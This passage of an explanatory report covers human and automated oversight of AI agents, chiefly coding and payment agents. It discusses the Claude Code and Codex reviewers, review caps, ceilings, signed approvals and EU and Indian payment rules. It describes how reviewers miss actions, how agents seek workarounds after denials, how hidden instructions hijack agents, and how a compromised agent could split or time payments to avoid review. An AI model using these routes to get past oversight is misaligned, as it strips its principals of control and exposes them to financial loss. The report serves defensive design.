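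The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because the user can reverse a bad edit through the project's version history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them. According to Anthropic, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for its requests, and hidden instructions in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A quick first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first pass flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user.

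Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of the good actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because the sample had only 52 bad actions, the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

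In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. As with the traveller's unusable ticket, the difficulty was working out what a general instruction covered.

For the August announcement, Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 89% of them, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. Its performance did not change with session length. These commands were clearly dangerous, though, whereas the real cases that caused trouble in the earlier test depended on what the user had meant.

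Anthropic's figures from real use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

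Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode through hidden instructions, and none succeeded. This is the most impressive result, but it provides the least evidence about the reviewer, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. With permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts against them succeeded.

A reviewer of this kind changes which actions deserve a person's time. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 actions are wrong, as in the break-even example, and that the classifier blocks 83% of them along with 0.4% of the good ones. It blocks about 81 actions, and an approver's attention is better spent on these because about 40 of them should go ahead. It lets through about 9,919, of which eight or nine are wrong, so p for this group falls from 0.5% to less than 0.09%. The break-even loss for adding a human review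 of them rises from $1,000 to about $5,800, even if people still catch 70% of the remaining mistakes. They may catch less, because a mistake the classifier misses may be hard for a person to spot too.

Automated review can also be worth its cost at much lower amounts. If a wrongly blocked action costs $20 to sort out, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds eight cents per review. Running the model costs another two cents, so the break-even loss is about $24. The calculation uses error rates from coding, so a company would need to measure them again for payments.

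### How Codex auto-review works

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review, but the agent must request approval for anything outside it, such as contacting a website or editing a file elsewhere. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, these requests go to a second Codex agent instead of a person.

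The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, which usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its relevant actions and their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information but can't change anything while doing so.

This is more context than Claude Code's classifier gets, and more of it comes from the agent or from sources an attacker could have written. When Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went too far. But without them, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a list from one it invented.

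If the reviewer refuses a request, Codex sends the agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must either take a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents tend to look for another way after a denial. Because the agent may ignore the instruction, Codex also interrupts it after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that type of denial.

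OpenAI calls auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It changes who approves the agent's requests, but it doesn't give the agent more folders or network access, and every action that needed approval before still needs it. The sandbox boundary acts like a mandate's review cap, except that it triggers review based on what the agent tries to access instead of how much it tries to spend. With auto-review on, the agent may still get to do more in practice, because an automated reviewer could accept a request that a careful person would have refused.

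The same arrangement could work for payments if the execution point first ran deterministic checks against the mandate. An attacker who fooled the reviewer could then get a bad payment approved within the mandate, but not one above the hard ceiling. Racioppi's design keeps model output out of the decision altogether, and an automated approver would reintroduce it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests.

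On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went further than the user wanted. It refused 99.3% of hijacking attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too minor to matter. OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test on, so they used artificial cases, which makes the rates hard to apply to ordinary work. Testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused.

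### Is this still human oversight?

One objection to automated review is that a model checking another model isn't human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Trębacz et al., 2026) argues for keeping people involved while an agent works. Agents can act in too many ways for anyone to test in advance, and checking the finished output misses errors, so someone has to judge their actions as they happen. An automated reviewer is an AI system with the same limits, and it may share blind spots with the agent, especially if one company trained both.

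People still choose the boundary, write the policy and can overrule the reviewer or stop the agent. They no longer approve each action individually, but if Anthropic's figures are roughly right, most of those approvals were already a formality. With three requests instead of 720, they also have time to think about each one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figures aren't comparable as error rates, but they suggest that people engage more when there is something to judge.

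The reply is convincing about safety in routine work, since a reviewer that stops 89% of dangerous commands protects a user better than one who stops 14%. It is less convincing about oversight, because the ability to inspect a reviewer's decisions doesn't mean anyone inspects them. Someone would have to check a sample of the actions the reviewer approved, including those that caused no complaint, and have the authority to change the policy if the sample contained mistakes.

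Neither company relies on the argument for the most serious actions. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it acknowledged in an earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action. Trębacz and colleagues add that auto-review doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

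### What does EU law require?

Two EU laws can require a person to be involved, whatever the break-even calculation shows. Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the current text, says providers must design these systems so that "natural persons" (human beings) can effectively oversee them during use. An automated reviewer could help but couldn't fill that role alone. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

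Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers probably falls outside both groups. High-risk systems already on the market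 when the rules begin to apply generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Approval fatigue is an example, since the company using an agent often decides how many requests each approver handles.

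Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018, according to Clarip's *GDPR Article 22 (Full Text)*. It covers decisions about individuals, whatever kind of system makes them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains that people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or significantly affects them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or expressly agreed to by the person. Even then, the organisation must have safeguards, which may include the right to have a person intervene.

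Article 22 is unlikely to cover paying an ordinary supplier's invoice, but it could cover refusing someone a loan. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains that "solely" automated means without meaningful and active human participation, so a quick click on "approve" may not take a decision outside Article 22. An approver who accepts everything would be hard to describe as participating in that way.

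The GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 22, may become looser. Domínguez de Olazábal, who criticises the European Commission's proposed reform in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), warns that it could let companies justify automated decisions simply because they had designed their service around them. The Council agreed its position on the reform on 21 October 2026, but Parliament had not yet adopted one, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force until they agree on a text.

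## How does a cap decide which actions go to review?

A payment above the review cap waits for review and may still go through, while a payment above the hard ceiling fails. In the purchasing example, the cap is $1,000 per payment and the ceiling is $5,000 a month. The table shows what happens to four payments in review-above-cap mode, assuming each is the first payment of the month.

| Payment | Above the cap? | Above the ceiling? | Result |
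|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | No | No | Runs automatically |
| $1,000 | No | No | Runs automatically |
| $1,400 | Yes | No | Waits for an approver |
| $6,000 | Yes | Yes | Fails |

The execution point should check the ceiling first. Otherwise it would send the $6,000 payment to an approver to review even though it was going to fail. The result also depends on what the agent has already spent. Once the agent has spent $4,500 in a month, a $900 payment fails even though it is below the cap.

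Vendors use the word "cap" for both kinds of limit. Fireblocks, which provides wallets and spending controls for companies that hold digital currency, has a per-transaction cap that rejects larger payments and a separate threshold above which a person must approve. It also treats the balance of the agent's wallet as a hard ceiling and advises companies to keep that balance small. This limits losses even if the rules are wrong. If an administrator accidentally sets the payment limit to $100,000 but the wallet holds $500, the agent can lose only $500 before the next top-up.

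### A payment of exactly the cap

The $1,000 payment runs without review because it equals the cap, and only larger amounts go to review. It would wait under AgentPay's "at or above" rule. In ACTEX's guide, payments under $250 proceed and payments above $250 pause, but the guide doesn't specify what happens at exactly $250.

People like round numbers, so a supplier's monthly fee may well be exactly $1,000. A rule that reviews only payments above $1,000 never sends that fee to an approver, while a rule that reviews payments of $1,000 or more sends it every month. The one-cent difference between the rules doesn't affect the risk, and anyone trying to avoid review can ask for $999 under either. But a company moving its mandates between products could switch rules without noticing. The mandate should state the comparison as well as the number, and someone should test it with a payment of exactly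 that amount.

It should also define which amount is compared with the cap. An invoice for $950 plus 8% tax totals $1,026, so the payment goes to review if the execution point compares the total with the cap, and runs without review if it compares the price before tax. The total is the safer choice because it is the amount that leaves the account.

### What a limit can count

An agent can avoid a $1,000 per-payment cap by splitting a payment. One payment of $1,400 waits for review, but two payments of $700 to the same supplier run automatically. The agent could make five payments of $1,000 without review, so the actual limit on unreviewed spending is the $5,000 ceiling.

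A payment may be split without anyone intending to avoid review, as when a supplier bills in two parts or an agent places a second order because the first left something out. The break-even rule for review assumes that a payment's amount reflects what is at stake, which isn't true when the payment is split. The usual remedy is a second limit that counts several payments together.

| What the limit counts | Example | What it stops | What gets past it |
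|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | $1,000 per payment | One payment of $1,400 | Two payments of $700 |
| Total to one payee | $1,000 per supplier per week | Two payments of $700 to one supplier | $700 each to two suppliers |
| Total to all payees | $2,000 per week | Three payments of $700 to three suppliers | $2,000 every week |
| Number of payments | Five per week | Fifty payments of $20 | Five payments of $1,000 |

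Each of these can trigger either a pause or a refusal. A pause makes more sense for a weekly total, because a busy week is a reason to check the payments but not necessarily to stop them.

According to Dakota's *Agentic Limits & Support Matrix*, a mandate can name up to 32 payees and limit the amount and number of payments to each one per week, per month or over the mandate's life. Because these limits apply to each payee separately, a limit of 1,000 USDC a month lets the agent spend 32,000 USDC a month if the mandate names 32 payees. Dakota has since added limits on totals across all payees.

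How much an agent can spend before reaching a cap also depends on when the period resets. Dakota's weeks begin on Monday and its months on the first, both at midnight UTC, so an agent with a $5,000 monthly limit could spend $5,000 on 31 March and another $5,000 on 1 April. AgentPay uses rolling periods, so a weekly limit covers the previous seven days. This prevents an agent from spending its full limit twice in two days, but staff will find it harder to work out when the agent can next make a large payment.

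AgentPay can also limit the total held on all of an agent account's open payment cards. With a limit of $100 in total and $25 per card, at most four cards holding the full $25 can be open at once. Pausing an agent stops new cards but leaves the open ones working, so up to this total could still be spent after someone pressed the emergency stop.

### The EU's low-value exemption

Payment regulators have dealt with the same problem for years, because customers find it tiresome to prove their identity for every small purchase. In the EU, providers must normally use strong customer authentication, which combines at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), in the consolidated text of September 2023, lets providers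 skip this for a remote payment of up to €30 if earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

The rule combines a per-payment cap with a cumulative limit that resets each time the customer authenticates. Contactless payments in shops have a similar rule, with limits of €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments.

Read literally, the totals cover only previous payments, not the new one. A customer who has spent exactly €100 could still make a €30 payment, bringing the total to €130. If the limit is on the number of payments instead, a sixth would pass because only five came before it, and six payments of €30 total €180. A principal who wants a firm $2,000 cap should include the new payment in the total.

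A cap's effect also depends on whose payments count toward it. In the European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asked whether the Article 16 limits apply to an account as a whole or separately to its owner and each authorized person, and whether card payments and transfers count together. A company with several agents faces the same question. If three agents each have a weekly budget of $2,000, together they could spend $6,000 a week without review, and a hijacker who controlled all three could spend all of it.

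The regulation also has exemptions that don't depend on a small amount. Providers may skip authentication for payees the customer has listed as trusted, and for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee after the first. They may also skip it for larger payments that a real-time analysis rates as low-risk, with thresholds of €100, €250 and €500, as long as the provider's fraud rate stays at or below a reference rate. A company could similarly raise its review cap for suppliers or agents with few errors and lower it again if errors increase.

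### India's e-mandates and UPI Circle

India uses a much higher threshold for recurring payments. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), a framework that took effect on 21 April 2026, covers mandates that let a merchant repeatedly charge a customer's card, prepaid account or bank account. Each payment above ₹15,000 (about $158) needs additional authentication, but the threshold is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The customer must also authenticate to set up the mandate and again for the first payment, though one check can cover both if they happen together.

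The framework limits each payment but sets no running total. It relies more on warning the customer. At least 24 hours before most charges, the card issuer or bank must tell the customer the merchant, the amount and the time, and the customer can opt out of that payment or the whole mandate. AWS's "notify" tier, by contrast, sends its message only after the action has run. Advance notice works for a subscription, which the merchant can schedule, but wouldn't work for concert tickets that sell out in minutes.

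The Indian and EU rules are better precedents for designing the threshold than for the review that follows. Authentication establishes that the customer is present and agrees to the payment, but the customer doesn't have to check whether the payment makes sense, so neither rule is quite a review cap.

UPI Circle, another Indian scheme, is closer to an agent mandate. UPI is the country's instant payment system, and UPI Circle lets one person pay from another's account. According to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024), a press release from the organisation that runs UPI, the account holder can choose between two forms:

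- Under full delegation, the other person completes payments alone, up to ₹5,000 each and ₹15,000 a month.
- Under partial delegation, the other person only requests payments, and the account holder completes each one with a PIN.

In NPCI's UPI Circle, full delegation corresponds to automatic mode with hard ceilings, and partial delegation corresponds to review mode. NPCI describes no option that lets small payments run and holds larger ones for review. An account holder can delegate to up to five people, so full delegation to all of them allows at most ₹75,000 a month.

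In October 2025, NPCI extended the scheme to devices and software. *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a note from the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co, describes this as a foundation for payments by AI agents. According to Mondaq's *Enabling delegated payments on UPI rails*, the per-payment and monthly limits are the same, and the device or program can pay only merchants in India. It can spend at most a total of ₹5,000 in the first 24 hours. Paytm, which uses UPI Circle for teenagers' pocket money, also allows only ₹500 in the first half hour, according to The Paypers' *Paytm Pocket Money*. A low initial limit makes sense for agents too, since a mistake in setting up a mandate is likely to show in the first few payments.

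India has also been preparing a protocol specifically for agents. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters report from 1 September, described a plan to let agents make small payments without approval for each one. Ten days later, Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that NPCI had put the protocol on hold. In *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, the policy analyst Sakhuja argued that users should be able to set both per-payment and cumulative limits. Sakhuja gives the example of an agent that exceeds its weekly budget because it reads two instructions separately.

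### Two requests at the same moment

A cumulative limit works only if the running total is correct when the execution point checks it. *Provable Authority* gives the example of an agent with $5,000 left to spend this month that submits two payments of $4,000 at once. If the software handles them in parallel, it compares each payment with the same $5,000 balance and approves both. The agent then spends $8,000, even though the software applied the rule correctly in each check.

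The solution is to reserve the money atomically, so that the system checks the balance and sets the money aside in one step that no other request can interrupt. One $4,000 request reserves its money, leaving only $1,000, so the other fails. The reservation becomes spending when the payment goes through, and the money returns to the budget if the payment fails or someone cancels it.

Review makes this harder because a reservation can last for hours. Suppose the purchasing agent has $2,000 left this month and submits a $900 payment while a $1,400 payment is waiting for approval. If the system has reserved $1,400 for the waiting payment, only $600 remains and the $900 payment fails, even though the approver may later refuse the larger one. If the system has reserved nothing, the $900 payment runs, and the approver may accept a $1,400 payment that can no longer go through.

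*Provable Authority* reserves the money before asking the approver. That is probably the better choice, because the money should still be available if the approver says yes. But a slow approver can then hold up routine payments, so reservations need a time limit. A hijacked agent could also tie up the month's budget by submitting a stream of large proposals, which would reserve the money until someone refuses them. Limiting the number of waiting proposals would help.

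If the execution point sends a payment to the bank and gets no reply, the money may or may not have moved. Releasing the reservation would let the agent spend money that may already be gone, and sending the payment again could pay the supplier twice. *Provable Authority* requires the system to find out what happened to the original payment before submitting another.

### Payments in another currency

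When a cap is in dollars and an invoice is in euros, the exchange rate can determine whether the payment goes to review. With a $1,000 cap and a rate of $1.10 per euro, a €900 invoice comes to $990 and is paid automatically. At $1.12 per euro, it comes to $1,008 and goes to review.

Two published rates can differ by more than that. The Paypers converted UPI Circle's monthly limit of ₹15,000 to about $178. The same amount is about $158 at the rate in Republic World's *Government Reportedly Plans to Introduce Agentic AI-Powered Payments on UPI*. With a cap of $170, a ₹15,000 payment would go to review at the first rate but run without review at the second.

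Several EU member states don't use the euro, so the EU had to settle how to convert its own thresholds. The European Banking Authority, in *Currency conversion of the EUR thresholds contained in the RTS*, tells providers to use the European Central Bank's average reference rate. They may round the result only to a figure that is unlikely to exceed the euro limit. In its example, €50 was worth £44.50 in September 2018 and as little as £43 in the previous year, so a limit rounded to £40 would have stayed below €50 throughout.

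A mandate could do the same by specifying where the exchange rate comes from and when it applies. The agent shouldn't supply the rate, because a hijacked agent could choose one that brings a payment below the cap. The simplest solution is to allow only one currency, as Dakota's mandates and AP2's amount range do, and either send payments in any other currency to an approver or refuse them.

### Does an approved payment use up the budget?

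In the purchasing example, the approved $1,400 payment counts toward the $5,000 ceiling, as do the automatic payments of $300 and $900. This is the right way to count if the company wants to control its total spending. But if approvers accept three $1,400 payments, only $800 remains for routine purchases for the rest of the month.

A company that mainly wants to control unreviewed spending could add a separate automatic budget, say $3,000 a month, that only automatic payments draw on. The agent would have $1,800 of that budget left. Once the budget ran out, even a $50 payment would need approval, but the agent could keep working. The approved payment would count toward the ceiling but not toward the automatic budget.

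Under the EU's low-value rule, each authentication resets the count. That is reasonable for stolen cards, since a thief probably can't authenticate, but it would be a poor rule for an agent. An approver who accepts a $1,400 payment for printers has learned nothing about the 20 small payments that came before it. A hijacked agent could submit a genuine invoice from time to time to reset the count and keep making small payments without review. The count should restart only if the approver has also looked at the earlier payments.

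### Can approval take a payment over the ceiling?

An approver acting under the mandate can't allow a payment above the mandate's hard ceiling. The company can still pay the $6,000 invoice on its own authority, but someone with that authority must decide to.

*Provable Authority*, a design from the vendor ChainIT, illustrates where that authority comes from with a $50,000 payment by Jane, the finance director of a fictional company. The company lets her approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver for anything above $25,000. The agent has a much smaller part of this authority, limited to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month, and only for approved cloud-service vendors.

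Before Jane and the second approver decide, the system checks the new vendor and the bank details and reserves the money. Once both have approved, it repeats its checks and issues a single-use credential that works only for this payment. The agent's monthly $25,000 is too small to cover the reservation, so the reservation has to count against some other limit.

Jane's approval doesn't change the agent's limits, and the payment was possible only because she already had authority for that amount. In the paper's words, "Approval cannot cure a lack of authority". Her approval would not have been enough for a $120,000 payment. The scenario illustrates a design and isn't evidence of how well it works in practice.

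The same $5,000 is therefore a hard ceiling in the agent's mandate and the point where people take over in the company's wider rules. This works as long as the people deciding have limits of their own. If anyone with access to the approval screen can accept a payment of any size, the agent's ceiling offers little protection.

### Changing a limit partway through the month

A company that keeps making exceptions may do better to raise the limit, but changing a mandate can accidentally give the agent a new budget. Until recently, a Dakota customer who wanted a higher limit had to cancel the mandate and sign a new one, which started with nothing spent. If an agent had already spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit and the customer raised the limit to 20,000, the agent could spend another 20,000 that month, for a total of 29,000.

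Dakota's *Amend a mandate* describes a beta feature that fixes this. The customer signs a new version of the same mandate, and past spending still counts toward the cap, so the agent in the example would have 11,000 left. Earlier versions remain readable, so an auditor can see which limit applied to a given payment. As before, the agent's own key can't sign the change.

Adding a payee can increase how much an agent can spend. If each payee has a separate limit of 1,000, one more payee lets the agent spend another 1,000, even though no amount has changed. Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the amended mandate has an overall ceiling on either the total amount or the number of payments. Swapping one payee for another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unused limit. Customers can always remove payees.

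Lowering a limit can stop payments altogether. If the agent has already spent 9,000 this month and the customer cuts the limit to 5,000, the agent can't pay anyone until the next month. Dakota advises developers to warn users about this, since someone who wants to reduce spending may not mean to stop it.

Amendments don't entirely solve the problem, because Dakota records spending separately for each mandate. If a customer signs a second mandate for the same payees instead of amending the first, the agent gets a second budget. A principal who wants one limit on everything an agent spends needs a counter that covers all the agent's mandates, or a wallet that holds no more than the limit.

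### When an amount cap counts the wrong thing

Even a cumulative cap can miss the risk if the principal wants to limit something other than money. *ActWithin* studies a case where the principal wants to allow one change of recipient in a batch of payments.

A finance agent must make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the payer approves the original recipient of each payment and one alternative, and allows at most one change. The company later decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The new recipient should then get 12 units, and the three other original recipients should get 4 each.

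An attacker who controls the agent can't forge a signature or add a recipient, but the agent already has valid permission to make all eight possible payments. The payments are due and the execution point doesn't yet have the company's choice of change, so it needs a rule that limits the damage while allowing any change the payer approved.

A cap can limit the total amount that goes to alternative recipients. It must be at least 12 units, or the agent can't make the change the company wants. But the attacker can use the same 12 units to redirect all three small payments and also send the large payment to its old recipient, so that all 24 units go to the wrong people.

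The other option is to allow one payment of any size to an alternative recipient. The attacker can still send the 12-unit payment to its old recipient and redirect one 4-unit payment, so 16 units go to the wrong recipients. But the other two payments must go to the correct recipients.

No rule can do better without more information. The payer approved in advance the option of keeping the original recipient of the 12-unit payment and changing one of the small payments. The execution point must accept that combination if the company chose it, and it cannot detect when the company chose something else.

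The general formula compares the two options when a change of recipient leaves the amount the same. Let q be the number of changes allowed and H the sum of the q largest payments. Let K be the largest total that the attacker can make from the other payments without exceeding H, and let S be the sum of the q largest of those other payments (or all of them, if there are fewer than q). Then the most that can go to the wrong recipients is

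H + K with the amount cap, and H + S with the count limit.

In the example, H is 12, K is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and S is 4, which gives 24 and 16. The count limit helps when the attacker could fit many small payments under a cap meant for one large one. If all the payments are the same size, or at least half of them may change, the two options give the same result.

A $1,000 review cap would not help here. If each unit is worth $75, the payments are $900, $300, $300 and $300. All are below the cap, so none would wait for an approver. The wrong recipients could get $1,800 with the amount cap or $1,200 with the count limit.

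The reduction of one third in this example is the largest possible when a quarter of the payments may change. The reduction was smaller on more realistic amounts. In simulated bank transactions, in batches of 16 to 64 and again with a quarter open to change, the count limit reduced the worst-case loss by 16% to 17%. On amounts from a set of test payment scenarios, the reduction was 10% to 13%, and it fell to 2.7% when the researchers kept the scenarios' original groups of payments and allowed one change. The researchers had to invent the recipients and the permitted changes, so it isn't clear how often real companies face this situation.

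The result also assumes that the execution point is trustworthy and keeps one shared count, and that the attacker can make any mixture of the approved payments before the deadline. The figures measure money sent to the wrong recipients before any refunds, and they don't include the chance that someone hijacks the agent.

The most important assumption is that the payments can't be delayed. If the execution point receives a trustworthy record of the company's choice before each payment is due, it can refuse every payment that doesn't match, and the loss in the model falls to zero. The record must be both signed and current, because the company may change its mind twice and an attacker could present the older decision. Delays of this kind happen with ordinary checks too. *ActWithin* cites an audit of the City University of New York, which had issued a replacement for a check, but someone cashed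 the original before the university stopped it. The university never recovered the extra $544.

Delaying payments helps even if only some of them can wait. Suppose the three 4-unit payments are due immediately, but the 12-unit payment can wait until the execution point has verified the company's choice. With the count limit in place, the worst-case loss falls from 16 units to 8.

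## What does an approver approve, and what is checked before the action runs?

In the purchasing example, the $1,400 payment is above the review cap, so it waits for an approver. Suppose it is for printers. The approver should decide on one exact payment of $1,400 to a particular bank account for a particular invoice. An approval for "the printer order" would let the agent fill in the amount and the account afterwards.

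The payment goes through six steps on its way from proposal to receipt.

| Step | What happens to the $1,400 payment | What can go wrong without the step |
|---|---|---|
| Store and hash | The execution point saves the exact payment and computes its action digest, a hash that changes if any detail changes | The agent changes the account after the approver has said yes |
| Display | Trusted software shows the approver the saved payment | The approver reads the agent's description, which may be wrong |
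| Sign | The approver signs the digest with a key that the agent can't use | Anyone who can edit the approvals database can invent an approval |
| Recheck | The execution point checks the mandate, the budget and the approval again | The payment goes out an hour after the company revoked the mandate |
| Run once | The execution point sends the saved payment and marks the approval as used | A retry pays the supplier twice |
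| Keep a receipt | The execution point records the payment, the approval and the result | Nobody can later establish which payment the approver accepted |

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) specifies most of this sequence. It is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress that the internet's main standards body has published but not adopted, and it comes from EMILIA Protocol, the company whose design it describes.

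### The action digest

In Schrock's draft, the saved action is a short record containing the type of action, the system it affects, the amount, currency, receiving account, agent, applicable policy and time of the request. Software writes the record in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, and hashes the result. Without a standard form, two programs could compute different hashes for the same payment. A system that receives an approval request must recompute the hash from the record and reject the request if the hashes don't match.

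A digest protects only the details that go into it. If the record contained the supplier's name but not the account number, the agent could switch the account without changing the digest. The record can also contain too much. If it included the current exchange rate for a payment in euros, the approver would have to start again every time the rate changed.

Schrock has the approver sign the digest along with the exact version of the company's policy, the service that should accept the approval, an expiry time (15 minutes after issue, in the example) and a random number that makes each approval unique. An approval meant for one bank therefore doesn't work at another, and one given under last month's policy doesn't satisfy this month's. If two people must approve, another random value ties both signatures to the same attempt, so nobody can combine one person's approval from Monday with another's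 from Tuesday.

The signature also prevents the approval tool's operator from forging an approval, provided only the approver holds the signing key. According to Schrock, approval today is typically a click in a workflow tool, and the tool's operator controls the database that records it. With signed approvals, the operator can still deliver requests and collect answers.

### What the approver sees

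Nobody can read a payment from its digest, a long string of letters and numbers, so the approver has to rely on a display. If the agent writes the display text, the approver may validly sign a payment they never saw described. For example, the agent might show "Printer invoice, $1,400" while the saved payment goes to a stranger's account. Schrock's draft therefore requires the signing software to build the display from the saved action, not from a separate description.

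Who writes the description can greatly affect how well automated approvers work. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that language models acting as approvers caught 98% of wrong actions when trusted software wrote the description, but 30% when the agent wrote it.

The agent's own explanation can still be useful. Schrock lets the agent choose one of six reasons for asking (for example, that the action can't be undone or that the payee is new) and add up to 280 characters of explanation. The approver's signature covers this statement too, so the record later shows what the agent claimed. Because the statement is still only a claim, the display should keep it visibly separate from the amount and the account.

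An optional part of the draft also puts a hash of the display into the data that the approver signs, so an auditor can check which text the software prepared. As Schrock acknowledges, this doesn't prove that the text reached the screen or that the approver understood it, and reviewers miss many mistakes even with a good display.

### Dynamic linking in EU law

EU law already ties the customer's approval of a remote payment to its details. The European Commission's 2018 regulation on payment authentication, which also contains the low-value exemption, calls this dynamic linking. When a provider applies strong customer authentication to a remote payment, Article 5 requires the following:

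- The payer sees the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The provider accepts the code only for the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process, and under Article 4 it may accept each code only once. The European Commission's introduction to the regulation says that remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud. It does not require a particular technology and names digital signatures as one acceptable basis for the code, so a signed action digest could qualify if it met the other security requirements.

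If the purchasing agent changed the account after the approver had authenticated the $1,400 payment, the code would no longer work. However, dynamic linking covers less than a full action digest. The code would still work if the agent ordered the wrong printers from the right supplier for the same $1,400. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. Read literally, that requirement doesn't fix how much each payee gets.

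The rule also allows for an amount that isn't known yet. The code must then be specific to the maximum the payer has agreed to. This is a useful model for agents buying things whose final price may vary slightly.

Dynamic linking might not apply to the company in the example, because Article 17 lets regulators exempt dedicated corporate payment systems that are at least as secure. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to vote on 14 December 2026 on a package that would replace PSD2, the directive that the regulation supplements. Most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

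### AP2's direct flow

In AP2's direct mode, the user approves an exact purchase, and no open mandate is involved. AP2's example runs as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the exact checkout.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays them, confirms the user's identity and signs both. A hash of the merchant's record links the two.
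4. The payment then goes through as in the autonomous flow, except that the credential provider and the merchant have no constraints to evaluate. The merchant still compares the Checkout Mandate with the current cart.

AP2 requires only one of its five roles, the trusted surface, to be non-agentic, which it defines as having deterministic code handle all communication with the surface and no language model do any of its processing. Merchants, payment processors and credential providers may use language models outside their checks. The stricter rule makes sense because the agent may have read hidden instructions on a seller's page, and a model drawing the approval screen could follow them too.

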